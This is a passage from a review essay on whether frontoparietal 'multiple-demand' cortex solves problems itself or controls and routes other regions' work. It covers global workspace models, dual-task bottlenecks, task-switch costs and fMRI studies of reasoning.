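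*Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* (2013) cites a proposal by Nicolas Rougier and others that prefrontal cortex itself searches for the activity pattern that suits a new problem. There is some evidence that this region represents candidate rules, as the view that the network solves problems itself requires. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) reports that both rats and humans find a rule by testing one hypothesis after another, and that prefrontal activity in both species reflects the hypothetical rules. However, the rats and humans tested these rules by acting and seeing what happened, so much of the evaluation came from feedback from the environment, whereas an internal search would have to evaluate the rules itself.

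Prior knowledge can sometimes make even those trials unnecessary. In *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* (Vaidya, Jones and colleagues, 2021), people used the structure of a task to act correctly in new conditions without feedback, and left mid-lateral prefrontal cortex represented that structure. Someone who knows how situations are related can carry an answer over from one to another. Reusing rules helps much less when the problem requires a rule the person has never learned, or when several familiar rules are possible and only their later consequences show which one to choose.

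## The global neuronal workspace: broadcast and routing

Flexible hub theory explains how people combine familiar rules, but many tasks also require several operations in order, with the result of one passed to the next. To add 2 to a number and then compare the sum with 5, the brain has to send the sum from the regions that add to the regions that compare. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the late 1980s as a theory of consciousness, offers an account of this transfer. The term "global workspace" comes from artificial intelligence. According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, it refers there to a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs can solve a problem together.

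In global workspace theory, specialist processors all over the brain work in parallel. At any moment, only one coalition of them sends its output to the workspace, which broadcasts it to all the others (Dehaene, 2026). The global neuronal workspace is a version of the theory that specifies the anatomy. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) identifies the workspace with nerve cells whose long axons link distant parts of the cortex. These cells are spread over many areas but especially common in dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex. They connect processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

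When one piece of information wins access to the workspace, some workspace cells suddenly become active together and the rest fall silent. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, call this ignition. They describe an experiment in which monkeys reported whether they had seen a faint stimulus. Visual areas often responded to stimuli the monkeys missed. Frontal cortex showed strong, sustained activity only when the monkeys reported a stimulus, even if none was there.

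The workspace and the multiple-demand (MD) network partly overlap. Both include dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex, but Mashour and colleagues also count the anterior temporal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the precuneus as possible workspace hubs, and these lie outside the MD core.

### Sending to all and sending to one

Broadcasting makes information available to every processor, while routing sends it to a chosen one. If the workspace broadcasts the sum 6, language regions can name it, memory regions can store it and number regions can compare it with 5. If a router sends the 6 only to the number regions, the others don't receive it. Routing requires something to choose the recipient. Broadcasting doesn't, but something still has to determine which processor acts on the information.

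Workspace theorists describe both broadcast and routing. Mashour and colleagues define the workspace by the availability of its contents to all processors, but they also call it a distributed "router". The 1998 model combines the two ideas. Its workspace cells amplify some processors and suppress others, so only some can use a broadcast. *A Model for Integrating Elementary Neural Functions into Delayed-Response Behavior* (Gisiger and Kerszberg, 2006) presents something closer to pure routing, a network in which executive units control the flow of signals between regions for vision, working memory and planning. Depending on the task, the network either holds a picture in memory or uses it to recall another picture that it has learned to associate with the first.

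If the brain broadcasts information, that information should turn up in regions that have no use for it. Mashour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sanchez and others in which a classifier used activity in visual areas to predict whether a person had detected a sound. The routing account gives no reason to expect this. However, the classifier only separated detected from undetected sounds, and a general rise in alertness after detection could produce the same result. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier could identify from visual cortex activity which of several sounds a person heard.

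### A workspace that finds the right setting

In the Stroop model of Cohen and colleagues, the experimenter switched on the task unit. Dehaene and colleagues wanted their network to find the right setting on its own. Their simulation has the same two pathways, with the word pathway again stronger, and adds a set of workspace units with partly random connections to both. A signal from the workspace multiplies the input to a processor by a factor between 0 and 2. Factors below 1 suppress the processor, and factors above 1 amplify it.

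The network reads words and names plain patches of colour without activating the workspace. When the task changes to naming the colour of a conflicting word, it starts making errors. Errors increase a vigilance signal that excites the workspace. Each error raises the signal by half of its remaining distance from the maximum, and each correct response lowers it by a tenth. Errors also weaken the connections between the active workspace units, so the current pattern of activity collapses and another replaces it. This "search phase", as Dehaene and colleagues call it, lasts about 30 trials, until the network settles on a pattern that amplifies colours and suppresses words. With further practice the colour pathway strengthens, and the workspace becomes inactive again.

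In the Stroop simulation, the workspace searches in the sense that matters for the dispute, because it produces candidates and discards those that fail. The candidates are settings of attention, though, and the network tests each one by responding and seeing whether it is rewarded. This resembles the learned gating of O'Reilly and Frank and has a similar weakness, because the network needs trial and error, whereas people can name ink colours as soon as they are asked. The wider theory also includes evaluation circuits that predict whether a workspace content will turn out well. These could reject a candidate before the person acts on it, but the Stroop simulation does not test them.

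### The router model

Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, built a more realistic network of about 21,000 simulated nerve cells and 46 million connections. It has two senses, which could stand for hearing and vision, and a separate motor circuit for each. A response develops in four steps:

1. A stimulus sets off a wave of activity through three levels of sensory cells. The highest level can keep a trace of the stimulus for a few hundred milliseconds.
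2. Task-setting cells, which represent the current instruction, excite the router cells that link the relevant stimuli to the right responses.
3. These router cells accumulate evidence from the senses until their activity reaches a threshold.
4. A burst of motor activity produces the response and inhibits the cells involved in the task, which frees the router.

Without input from the task-setting cells, a stimulus still activates the sensory levels strongly, but the router never reaches its threshold and nothing happens.

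The "router" cells do more than route. Each group represents a combination of a stimulus and a response, like the prefrontal cells that Asaad recorded in monkeys, and the group's threshold determines the decision. So even a model built around routing places a small computation in the frontoparietal network, though one that requires no search. The model also gives each mapping its own cells, which would be impossible for the enormous number of tasks that people can do. Its designers say they did not investigate how a finite number of cells could encode a large repertoire.

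### When two tasks overlap

The model was meant to explain why people struggle to do two easy tasks at once. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses a key with one hand, then sees a letter and presses a key with the other. If the letter follows soon after the tone, the second response is delayed, even though the tasks use different senses and different hands. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

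The usual explanation divides each task into perception (P), a central decision (C) and movement (M), and assumes that only one central decision can run at a time. The second decision has to wait until the first has finished and the second stimulus has been through perception:

second response time = larger of (P1 + C1) and (gap + P2) + C2 + M2 − gap

The gap is the time between the two stimuli, and each response time runs from its own stimulus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception and movement take 100 milliseconds each and the decision takes 200. The table gives the second response time in milliseconds, first for this basic case and then with 50 milliseconds added to one stage of the second task:

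| Gap | Basic case | Slower perception | Slower decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 650 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 550 |
| 200 | 400 | 450 | 450 |
| 300 | 400 | 450 | 450 |

At short gaps, every extra millisecond between the stimuli makes the second response a millisecond faster. Slower perception of the second stimulus doesn't delay the response at these gaps, because the second task would have been waiting anyway, but a slower decision always does. People show both patterns. For example, replacing the digit 3 with the word "three" slows a comparison of numbers, but not when the comparison has to wait for another task.

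Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced these effects in a network where the second stimulus passes through the sensory levels normally, and its trace then waits until the router is free. If another image follows and masks the second stimulus, the trace may fade during the wait. The network responded correctly to a masked second stimulus on 49 per cent of trials when it came 50 milliseconds after the first, and on 90 per cent when it came 500 milliseconds after. People miss stimuli in a similar way, an effect known as the attentional blink.

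The model network does not explain why the brain would have a serial stage, because its designers built one in by making the two groups of task-setting cells inhibit each other. They acknowledge that this inhibition is strictly necessary only when tasks conflict, and the tasks in the model did not. One suggestion is that the brain uses this inhibition for every pair of tasks, whether or not they conflict. Another is that real router cells take part in many mappings, so two mappings active at once would blend into a wrong one.

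The stage may not be strictly serial. In 2003 Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicoeur proposed that two decisions can share a limited central capacity. If the stimuli appear together and the first task gets 80 per cent of the capacity while both decisions are under way, the first decision takes 250 milliseconds instead of 200. By then, 50 milliseconds' worth of the second decision is done. The second decision then gets the full capacity and finishes when it would have if the decisions had been made one at a time. Sharing therefore predicts the same second response times as the table, but it delays the first response from 400 to 450 milliseconds.

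In most experiments the first response is not delayed, which favours a serial stage. But experimenters usually tell people to respond to the first stimulus first, and people might then give nearly all their capacity to the first task even if they could share it between tasks. When people can choose the order, they sometimes respond to the second stimulus first.

Brain imaging shows that when two tasks overlap, parietal and prefrontal activity for the second task comes several hundred milliseconds late, roughly where workspace theorists expect the delay. This doesn't identify the source of the delay, since regions that act after the bottleneck would also be late. Each task involves one stimulus and a known response, so there is no solution to search for. If MD cortex is the bottleneck, it is needed even to link a tone to a key, which fits control and routing better than the idea that it mainly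 searches for solutions.

### A two-step calculation as a mental program

Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, proposed that a chain of such decisions could form a mental program. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads one symbol at a time from a tape and changes the symbol and its own state according to fixed rules. In the brain, working memory would take the place of the tape. The rules would be productions, which pair a condition with an action, such as "if the sum is ready, compare it with 5".

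Suppose a person has to add 2 to a number and say whether the result is larger than 5, and the number is 4. On this proposal, the calculation would run roughly as follows:

1. The sight of the 4 and the memory of the instructions excite the cells for the production "add 2". These compete with the cells for other productions until one group reaches its threshold.
2. The winning production mobilises the regions that do arithmetic, and the result, 6, enters working memory.
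3. The new contents of memory favour "compare with 5", which wins the next competition and brings in the regions that compare quantities.
4. The result, "larger", favours the production that makes the person say so.

Each cycle takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds. Many processors contribute to the competition in parallel, but only one production wins. The cycle resembles one of Duncan's attentional episodes, though this account is more explicit about how one step leads to the next.

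Real calculations are less orderly than a strict chain of steps. Zylberberg and colleagues report that people who add 2 to a number and then compare the sum with 5 seem to start comparing before they have finished adding. If the number is 4, an early comparison would favour "smaller", even though the sum is 6. A strict chain would prevent this mistake, because the comparison couldn't start until the sum was ready. The proposal allows some overlap, since weak inputs may partly activate a production before its turn, but this overlap makes the brain less like a Turing machine.

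Recordings from monkeys show a sequence of operations more directly. The monkeys traced a curve to a coloured marker and then looked for a disc of the same colour. Cells in primary visual cortex responded to the display after 41 milliseconds, to the traced curve after 192 and to the matching disc after 435. Visual cortex took part in both operations and helped carry the result of one to the other. The recordings came only from visual cortex, so the idea that frontal and parietal productions started each operation remains a hypothesis.

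### The claim about consciousness

The workspace theory claims both that a frontoparietal system selects information and makes it available to specialist regions, and that this availability is what we experience as being conscious of something. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001) connects the two claims by arguing that novel combinations of operations require consciousness. But the first claim could be true even if the second is false, and only the first bears on what the MD network does. *Apophatic science* points out that the workspace in the Stroop simulation is a place where reward and vigilance signals combine with inputs, and that we can describe this without mentioning experience.

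A large test of the workspace theory in 2025 was mainly about consciousness. It compared the theory with integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by how far a system forms an irreducible whole and locates it mainly in the back of the cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the rival predictions, and its authors included leading proponents of both theories. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of this project, called Cogitate.

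The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures that stayed on the screen for different lengths of time. According to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, separate groups took part in the fMRI, in the MEG and EEG recordings, and in recordings from electrodes inside the skull. The workspace theory predicted ignition in prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because the content of experience changes both times. The researchers did not find the second ignition. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, poor sensitivity can't explain its absence, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared and other regions responded when they disappeared. Prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features of the pictures. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony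 within the back of the cortex, which was also absent. The consortium did not declare either theory the winner.

Workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. An earlier argument by Mashour and colleagues suggests one possible defence. They questioned whether people truly see stimuli that don't matter to their task, or merely could see them if they paid attention. Participants might likewise not have noticed the moment a picture vanished. But this defence could excuse almost any missing ignition unless researchers independently measure what people noticed. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice.

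The missing response is much less of a problem for the claim about function. If people don't have to do anything when a picture disappears, a system that routes information for tasks has nothing to route. Cogitate therefore weakens the case that prefrontal ignition marks every change in experience, but provides little evidence about whether frontoparietal cortex controls a two-step calculation.

### Whether a chain of steps solves problems

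A Turing machine with enough tape and the right program can carry out any computation, including a search. A brain that chains productions could in principle do the same within the limits of its memory. The chain would amount to the General Problem Solver if one production compared the current state with the goal, another retrieved a possible move, and a third rejected moves that didn't help reach the goal.

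But a system that can run any program still needs a program to run. Zylberberg and colleagues propose that the next production is the one most favoured by current inputs, memories of the goal and past rewards. This selection doesn't involve predicting where each production would lead. To search, the system would have to run a program with steps for imagining a move, evaluating it, and keeping or discarding it.

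*A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) showed how nerve cells might store a value in a variable, retrieve it and compare it with another. Its supplement describes a version of the model that rearranges coloured blocks in up to three columns, a puzzle much like the Tower of London. The researchers chose a single goal arrangement, and a good list of rules can reach a fixed goal without comparing alternative moves, so solving the puzzle does not show that the model plans.

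If the chain does run a search, several regions may carry it out together. Memory regions could hold an imagined arrangement, evaluation circuits could judge it, and frontoparietal cortex could start each step. The whole system would then solve problems in general, while MD cortex only controlled and routed the work. Mashour and colleagues similarly say that people solving matrix problems use an exchange of information between regions that represent shapes, numbers and positions to form hypotheses about how the cells are related. They don't say which region produces the hypotheses. The workspace has a larger role in the 1998 theory, which describes the changing activity of workspace neurons as a "generator of diversity" that keeps producing hypotheses and testing them on the world.

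Neither version explains where new programs come from. Zylberberg and colleagues list as open questions how the brain learns sequences by trial and error and how it represents programs nested inside other programs. Trial and error can't be the only source of new programs, since people can add 2 to a number and compare the result with 5 as soon as they hear the instructions.

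## Task-switch costs and whether a separate process sets up a task

To follow a new instruction, the brain has to turn it into a task set, a configuration of attention, rules and responses that suits the task. On the control-and-routing view, MD cortex prepares the task and other regions perform it, so preparation must be a separate operation. It should take time and leave traces that performance doesn't. Psychologists have looked for these traces mainly by having people switch between tasks.

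### The cost of changing tasks

In 1927 Jersild asked people to add 6 to each number in a list, subtract 3 from each, or alternate between the two. People take longer on mixed lists than on single-task lists, but they also have to keep two tasks in mind, which might itself slow them down. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, avoided this problem by using the fixed order AABB, in which people keep both tasks in mind throughout and switch tasks on every second trial. Each trial showed a letter and a digit together in one of four squares. In the upper squares people judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the lower squares whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. The pair moved clockwise, so people always knew which task came next.

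The switch cost compares the two kinds of trial:

switch cost = mean response time on switch trials − mean response time on repeat trials

*The impact of food stimuli and fasting on cognitive control* gives mean times for 110 people who alternated between a task about food and a task about digits. Arranged as an AABB sequence, they are:

| Trial | Task | Type | Response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
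| 1 | Food | Switch | 610 |
| 2 | Food | Repeat | 543 |
| 3 | Digits | Switch | 773 |
| 4 | Digits | Repeat | 606 |

The switch cost is 67 milliseconds for the food task and 167 for the digit task.

Rogers and Monsell also varied the time between a response and the next stimulus. The switch cost fell as this interval grew to 0.6 seconds, but a large cost remained even with 1.2 seconds to prepare. The cost that remains after ample preparation is called the residual switch cost. It affected only the first trial of the new task, even in an experiment where the task changed on every fourth trial.

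The switch cost is the response time on switch trials minus the response time on repeat trials, so it can shrink without switching getting faster. In *Stimulus-level interference disrupts repetition benefit during task switching in middle childhood*, the cost fell from 187 milliseconds at the shortest interval to 128 at the longest, partly because repeat trials slowed by 73 milliseconds between the 600 and 1,200 millisecond intervals.

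### Reconfiguring the task set

Rogers and Monsell concluded that people actively reconfigure their task set when the task changes. People can do part of this in advance, but the rest has to wait until a relevant stimulus appears. The stimulus can also evoke the wrong task set, which would explain why switch costs were larger when the pair included a character that belonged to the other task.

The cost might instead fall because the old task set fades during the interval. But Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010) note in *Control and Interference in Task Switching* that longer intervals reduced the cost only when Rogers and Monsell kept the interval constant within a block of trials, not when it varied unpredictably. Fading should not depend on whether people know how long they have, but deliberate preparation might. In other experiments, a cue announces each task, and researchers vary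 the time after the cue while holding the total interval constant. Switch costs often still fall when people have longer to use the cue.

This account allows more than one explanation of the residual cost. Ritske De Jong proposed in 2000 that people can prepare completely but sometimes fail to do so. If they prepared on 70 per cent of trials, and an unprepared switch added 200 milliseconds to the response time, the average cost would be 60 milliseconds. De Jong's model fits the spread of response times well, but it uses well-prepared repeat trials as a fully prepared baseline. Kiesel and colleagues doubt that people are fully prepared on these trials, because they are slower on repeat trials in mixed blocks than in blocks with a single task.

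If De Jong is right, setting up a task can be entirely separate from performing it, as the control-and-routing view requires. But the two overlap if part of the set-up always happens only after the stimulus appears.

### Carry-over from the previous task

Allport, Styles and Hsieh (1994) proposed that the switch cost comes from the persistence of the previous task set, which they called task-set inertia. Their best evidence is that in the Stroop task, switching to word reading slows people more than switching to colour naming, even though reading is easier and more practised. If the switch cost were the time needed to set up the new task, it should be smaller for reading. Task-set inertia explains why it is larger, because people have to strengthen colour naming or suppress reading to name a colour, and the after-effects slow them when they return to reading. Bilingual people show the same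 pattern, with larger switch costs when they switch into their first language.

Kiesel and colleagues also describe limits to this evidence. Nick Yeung and Stephen Monsell found that the asymmetry in switch costs reversed when the word appeared some time after the colour, although the word still interfered. Carry-over must therefore depend on how strongly the tasks compete at that moment, not just on which is easier.

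Recordings of brain activity show the persistence more directly. Evans, Herron and Wilding (2015), in *Direct Real-Time Neural Evidence for Task-Set Inertia*, had people switch between a memory task and a perceptual task every two trials. An electrical signal of memory retrieval persisted on the first perceptual trial, where it served no purpose, and was much weaker on the second. People with more of this activity also had larger behavioural switch costs. Yeung and others similarly found, in an fMRI study of face and word judgments, that activity in regions relevant to the competing task predicted the size of the switch cost.

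Carry-over makes the switch cost a worse measure of set-up time, but it doesn't remove the need for a task set. In the Stroop model of guided activation, carry-over would correspond to the old task's unit staying partly active after the task changes, and something would still have to activate the new task's unit. This step might be quick, or it might also happen on repeat trials, in which case subtracting repeat-trial response times from switch-trial response times would hide it.

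### Retrieving the response without a task set

Gordon Logan and Claus Bundesen (2003) questioned whether people reconfigure anything when they switch tasks. In most experiments with cues, the cue changes whenever the task changes, so the slowing measured after a switch includes the time taken to read a new cue. Logan and Bundesen gave each task two cues, so the cue could change while the task stayed the same. Responses slowed considerably when only the cue changed, and changing the task as well did not always slow them further.

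In their model, a person encodes the cue and the stimulus and uses the two together to retrieve a response from memory. The cue "odd or even" with the digit 7 retrieves "left key", for example, and the cue "high or low" with the same digit retrieves "right key". Repeating a cue makes it quicker to encode. If encoding times follow an exponential distribution, the average encoding time still left when the stimulus appears is:

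remaining time = mean encoding time × e^(−preparation time ÷ mean encoding time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new cue takes 400 milliseconds to encode on average and a repeated cue takes 200:

| Preparation time (ms) | Remaining, new cue (ms) | Remaining, repeated cue (ms) | Switch cost (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 147 | 27 | 120 |
| 800 | 54 | 4 | 50 |

In the model, the switch cost shrinks with preparation but does not disappear, even though no separate process sets up the task. Some cost remains because some cues take a long time to encode. Darryl Schneider and Logan (2005) found a residual cost of 58 milliseconds after 800 milliseconds of preparation, and their version of the model predicted 46 milliseconds.

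This account is the strongest challenge to the control-and-routing reading, because it explains how the main evidence for reconfiguration could arise without any reconfiguration. But an experiment by Miriam Gade and Iring Koch is hard to reconcile with this account. People learned that one shape meant "judge the letter" and another meant "judge the digit", and then the researchers swapped the meanings. For some letter-digit pairs, both tasks required the same key, so the old combination of cue and pair still gave the correct response. People still became slower on these pairs, as expected if the cue first activated a task. Catherine Arrington and others found substantial task-switch costs even when people had to press a key to identify the task before responding to the stimulus.

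Stored combinations also can't explain how people follow new instructions, as participants did in the experiments with 64 tasks. The model could replace some of the raw combinations with general categories, such as "odd", but it would then need a way to keep the relevant category active, which is much of what a task set does.

Memory still seems to contribute to the measured cost. *Feature Integration and Task Switching* reports smaller switch costs after controlling for repeated stimuli, responses and cues. *An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects* goes further and tries to explain the costs through memories of earlier trials, without the homunculus that theories of control tend to tacitly assume.

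### Where the argument stands

Most reviewers now attribute the switch cost to both carry-over from the previous task and the time needed for reconfiguration. Monsell's own review, *Task switching* (2003), takes this view, and *Exploring the ERP trace of task-set control* likewise treats the two explanations as compatible. There is less agreement about what people do when they prepare, which *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* describes as still debated.

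One reason is that people also prepare for repeat trials. Kiesel and colleagues cite several experiments in which a longer warning or a more predictable task speeded repeat trials as much as switch trials. In brain scans, Marcel Brass and Yves von Cramon likewise found preparatory activity before both kinds of trial at the inferior frontal junction, on the side of the frontal lobe. In a later experiment they presented two cues in a row, and activity there was stronger when the second cue changed the task than when it was only a different cue for the same task. Both conditions required reading a new cue, so this is some of the best evidence that lateral frontal cortex updates the task set. But preparation and performance are still hard to separate with fMRI when they follow each other so closely, and Kiesel and colleagues consider the imaging evidence inconclusive.

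If people refresh the task set on every trial, the switch cost measures only the extra work on switch trials, so the start of a series of trials may reveal more about setting up a task.

### The slow first step

Farooqui and Manly (2018), in *We do as we construe*, asked 15 people to choose between two numbers on each trial. A blue border meant "choose the smaller value" and a green border meant "choose the smaller font". The colour varied unpredictably. People also counted the trials silently in threes or fives, which encouraged them to treat each group as one episode. The count had no bearing on which number to choose.

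For groups of three, the mean response times in milliseconds were:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changed | 1,014 | 938 | 902 |
| Rule repeated | 968 | 785 | 782 |
| Difference | 46 | 153 | 120 |

The first trial in each group was the slowest, and it was slower still in groups of five trials (1,084 milliseconds after a change of rule and 1,058 after a repeat). It was no less accurate than later trials, whereas changing the rule normally made people both slower and less accurate. Farooqui and Manly propose that people assemble a program for the whole episode before the first trial, and that a longer episode requires a larger program. The program can't have been a memorised list of rules, because nobody knew which rule would come next.

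The switch cost also seemed to disappear between the end of one group and the start of the next. On Farooqui and Manly's account, replacing the program resets the settings beneath it, so a repeated rule has to be set up again just like a new one. The table supports this, because repeating the rule on trial 1 took longer than changing it on trials 2 or 3. The cost at the boundary may not be exactly zero, though, since its 95 per cent confidence interval for both group lengths combined ran from −19 to 54 milliseconds.

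The cost might also have been hidden rather than absent. If the brain can update the rule while it restarts the count, the slower process determines the response time. Slow perception can be hidden this way when someone does two tasks at once. Restarting a count might delay the first trial, but it isn't obvious why returning to "one" should take longer after five than after three. Farooqui and Manly found the same signs when they grouped trials by timing or with an irrelevant border.

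### Lower MD activity at the start of demanding episodes

If MD cortex assembles such a program, its activity should be higher at the start of a more demanding episode. In *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, Tamer Gezici, Ausaf Farooqui and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They ran four fMRI experiments and one on pupil size, which usually increases with mental effort:

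| Experiment | Harder and easier versions | Start of the harder version | Later in the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | Match a spoken letter to the one three back, or one back | MD activity lower | Higher |
| 2 (30 people) | Judge by touch which of two shapes is larger, with a small or a large difference | Lower, but weakly | Higher |
| 3 (31 people) | Count pictures that match the one three back, or two back | Lower | Rises after the initial fall |
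| 4 (30 people) | Remember the angles of two lines, or one, during another memory task | Lower | Higher at the next step |
| 5 (30 people) | Same task as experiment 4 | Pupils smaller | Pupils larger at the next step |

"Lower" here means lower than at the start of the easier version. Experiment 3 included another 29 people, who responded to each picture separately instead of keeping a running count. Their MD activity rose at the start of a sequence, whereas in people counting three-back matches it fell below its initial level.

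The evidence for a difference between the start and the rest of the episode was much weaker in experiment 2. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a model with the effect and one without it, was about a million in experiment 1 but only 1.5 in experiment 2, which is close to no evidence either way.

Experiment 4 is the most informative. Its harder episodes began with two lines to memorise instead of one. A heavier memory load normally increases MD activity, but at this step activity was lower in most MD regions. At the second step everyone saw two new lines, and people already remembering two lines showed more activity than those remembering one. A simple link between activity and current memory load can't explain this reversal.

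The effect of difficulty reversed again between steps 3 and 4, when people recalled the lines. Gezici and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that people treated recall as a new episode. That is plausible but needs a separate test.

### Whether the drop could be an artefact

Because fMRI is slow, researchers have to estimate how much of the signal belongs to the start of an episode. In the first two experiments, Gezici and colleagues modelled each episode as a brief response at the start, a constant level throughout and a brief response at the end. This model can produce a false drop at the start if activity builds up gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activity stays at 2 during an easy episode and climbs from 2 to 4 during a hard one. The model would set the constant level for the hard episode at about 3 and add a start response of about −1, although both episodes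 began at the same level.

To address this, the researchers removed the constant level from the model. The higher activity later in hard episodes should then have pushed the estimate for the start upwards, but the estimate stayed negative in both experiments, though it was smaller. In experiments 3 and 4, they estimated activity in successive two-second periods without assuming a shape for the response. Experiment 4 also had variable gaps between steps. Modelling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

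Another problem is that the harder episodes in experiment 1 began with fewer decisions, which could lower MD activity without any special process for starting an episode. On the first three trials of a three-back episode, people only listened to each letter and pressed any button, while in the one-back task they started comparing letters on the second trial. This difference can't explain experiment 4, where the harder version had more to encode from the start. Experiment 2 also had no such imbalance, and it produced the weakest effect.

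Pupil size gives independent evidence that the start of a hard episode differs from the start of an easier one. The difference was present before the lines appeared and after they disappeared, so the sight of an extra line can't have caused it. But people whose pupils shrank more at the start of hard episodes tended to lose more accuracy when they later recalled the lines. Smaller pupils may therefore be a sign of difficulty setting up the task rather than of success.

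### What this means for MD cortex as a controller

Gezici and colleagues still argue that the brain sets up tasks, by installing a program that prepares the later changes in attention and memory. They think installing this program makes different demands from carrying it out. They suggest that the brain may adjust many connections at the start of an episode, which would reduce irrelevant activity and so lower the signal. The network becomes more active again during the episode and produces a burst of activity at the end, which was larger after harder episodes in experiments 1 and 2. They interpret this burst as the dismantling of the program.

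This is evidence for a distinct set-up process, but against the simplest version of Duncan's proposal, in which MD cortex itself sets up the mental program. The experiment with memorised picture pairs supports the same conclusion, because the extra pairs had no effect on MD activity at the cue.

Lower activity does not prove that MD cortex is uninvolved, since a region could do important work while its total signal falls. But the drop also occurs outside the network. *Hierarchical Cognition Causes Task-Related Deactivations but Not Just in Default Mode Regions* reports a similar drop at the start of an episode in auditory cortex, during a task without sounds, and in the part of the brain that senses the unused hand. These regions are very unlikely to have been setting up the task. Such a widespread drop looks more like an effect of starting an episode than a sign of which region controls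 it.

MacDonald's Stroop experiment found higher frontal activity during preparation, which seems to conflict with Gezici's results. The two findings might be compatible, because MacDonald's cue prepared people for one response, while the episodes in Gezici's experiments involved several steps. MD cortex could set up each step, as Duncan's attentional episodes require, while a wider process sets up the overall plan. The control-and-routing reading would then still hold in a narrower form.

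The higher MD activity during episodes fits the problem-solving reading if MD cortex works on the task after something else has set it up. But the activity fits control during the task equally well, because remembering letters or line angles requires almost no search.

All these participants had also practised the tasks, so they might have retrieved a program instead of building one. A better test would give people a new combination of rules in every episode and vary the combination's novelty separately from its difficulty. If MD cortex builds the program, its activity patterns should encode the new rules at the start of the episode, even if its total activity falls. Disrupting the network with magnetic pulses then should also cause errors later in the episode, after the stimulation has ended.

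## Which kinds of hard reasoning engage the network

Most of the tasks in the switching experiments were easy once participants had set them up, so hard reasoning provides a different test of whether MD cortex solves problems itself or controls and routes the work of other regions. If MD cortex runs a general search for solutions, any new problem should raise its activity, and demanding tasks with nothing to work out should raise it much less. Brain scans don't clearly support either prediction. One kind of hard reasoning seems to leave MD activity unchanged, and some tasks with nothing to solve raise it strongly.

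### Finding a rule and judging a conclusion

Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from examples, and deductive reasoning means working out what follows from given statements. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, who each did at least some of the study's reasoning tasks.

The induction task used short lists of digits. A person might see that [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7] and have to say what [8, 6, 3] becomes. One possible rule is to copy the last digit to the front, which gives [3, 8, 6, 3]. Another is to write the list backwards and then forwards, writing the first digit only once, which gives [3, 6, 8, 6, 3]. People learned whether their guess was right and then saw another list. After eight lists, the researchers revealed the rule, and people applied it to two more. Finding the rule requires search, because people have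 to produce candidate rules and reject the ones that fail.

In the deduction task, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. An easy form of argument is modus ponens: "If the lamp is on, the door is locked. The lamp is on. So the door is locked." Modus tollens is harder: "If the lamp is on, the door is locked. The door is not locked. So the lamp is off." One way to check it is to suppose that the lamp is on, notice that the door would then be locked, and reject the supposition.

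A third task, matrix reasoning, mixes induction and deduction. People saw four patterns and picked the one that broke the rule.

| Task | Harder condition | Easier condition | People | MD activity in the harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Find the rule | Apply a rule already revealed | 17 | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Matrix reasoning | Odd one out in an intelligence-test item | Odd one out among simple shapes | 17 | Higher (p < 0.001) |
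| Deduction | Modus tollens | Modus ponens | 23 | No reliable difference (p > 0.48) |

People were slower and less accurate on modus tollens than on modus ponens, so the deduction task did become harder. They took longer without a measurable rise in MD activity, which is some evidence against the objection that this activity only reflects time on task.

A p-value above 0.48 doesn't show that the two responses were equal, and each person judged only 16 to 32 arguments of each form. But the result has some independent support from Coetzee and Monti, who devised the deduction task and reported in 2018 that the areas sensitive to deduction differ from those sensitive to general difficulty.

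### Why the result troubles both readings

A defender of the problem-solving reading can reply that modus tollens involves almost no search, because the conclusion is already on the screen and there is only one supposition to try. Induction offers many candidate rules, so it should engage the network more. But the amount of search does not easily explain the results of the memory task that Kean and colleagues used to locate the network in each person. MD activity is reliably higher when people remember the positions of eight squares in a grid than when they remember four, although neither version offers candidate solutions.

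Proponents of the control-and-routing reading can reply differently. Both kinds of argument have two premises, a conclusion and the same two possible responses, so people have the same number of parts to keep in mind. Only the inference is harder, and a specialist region could make it. However, on Duncan's account, MD cortex should help whenever reasoning needs another step. Supposing something, working out its consequence and comparing that with the second premise seems to take at least one more step than modus ponens. If MD cortex doesn't organise that step, proponents of the control reading need to explain what does.

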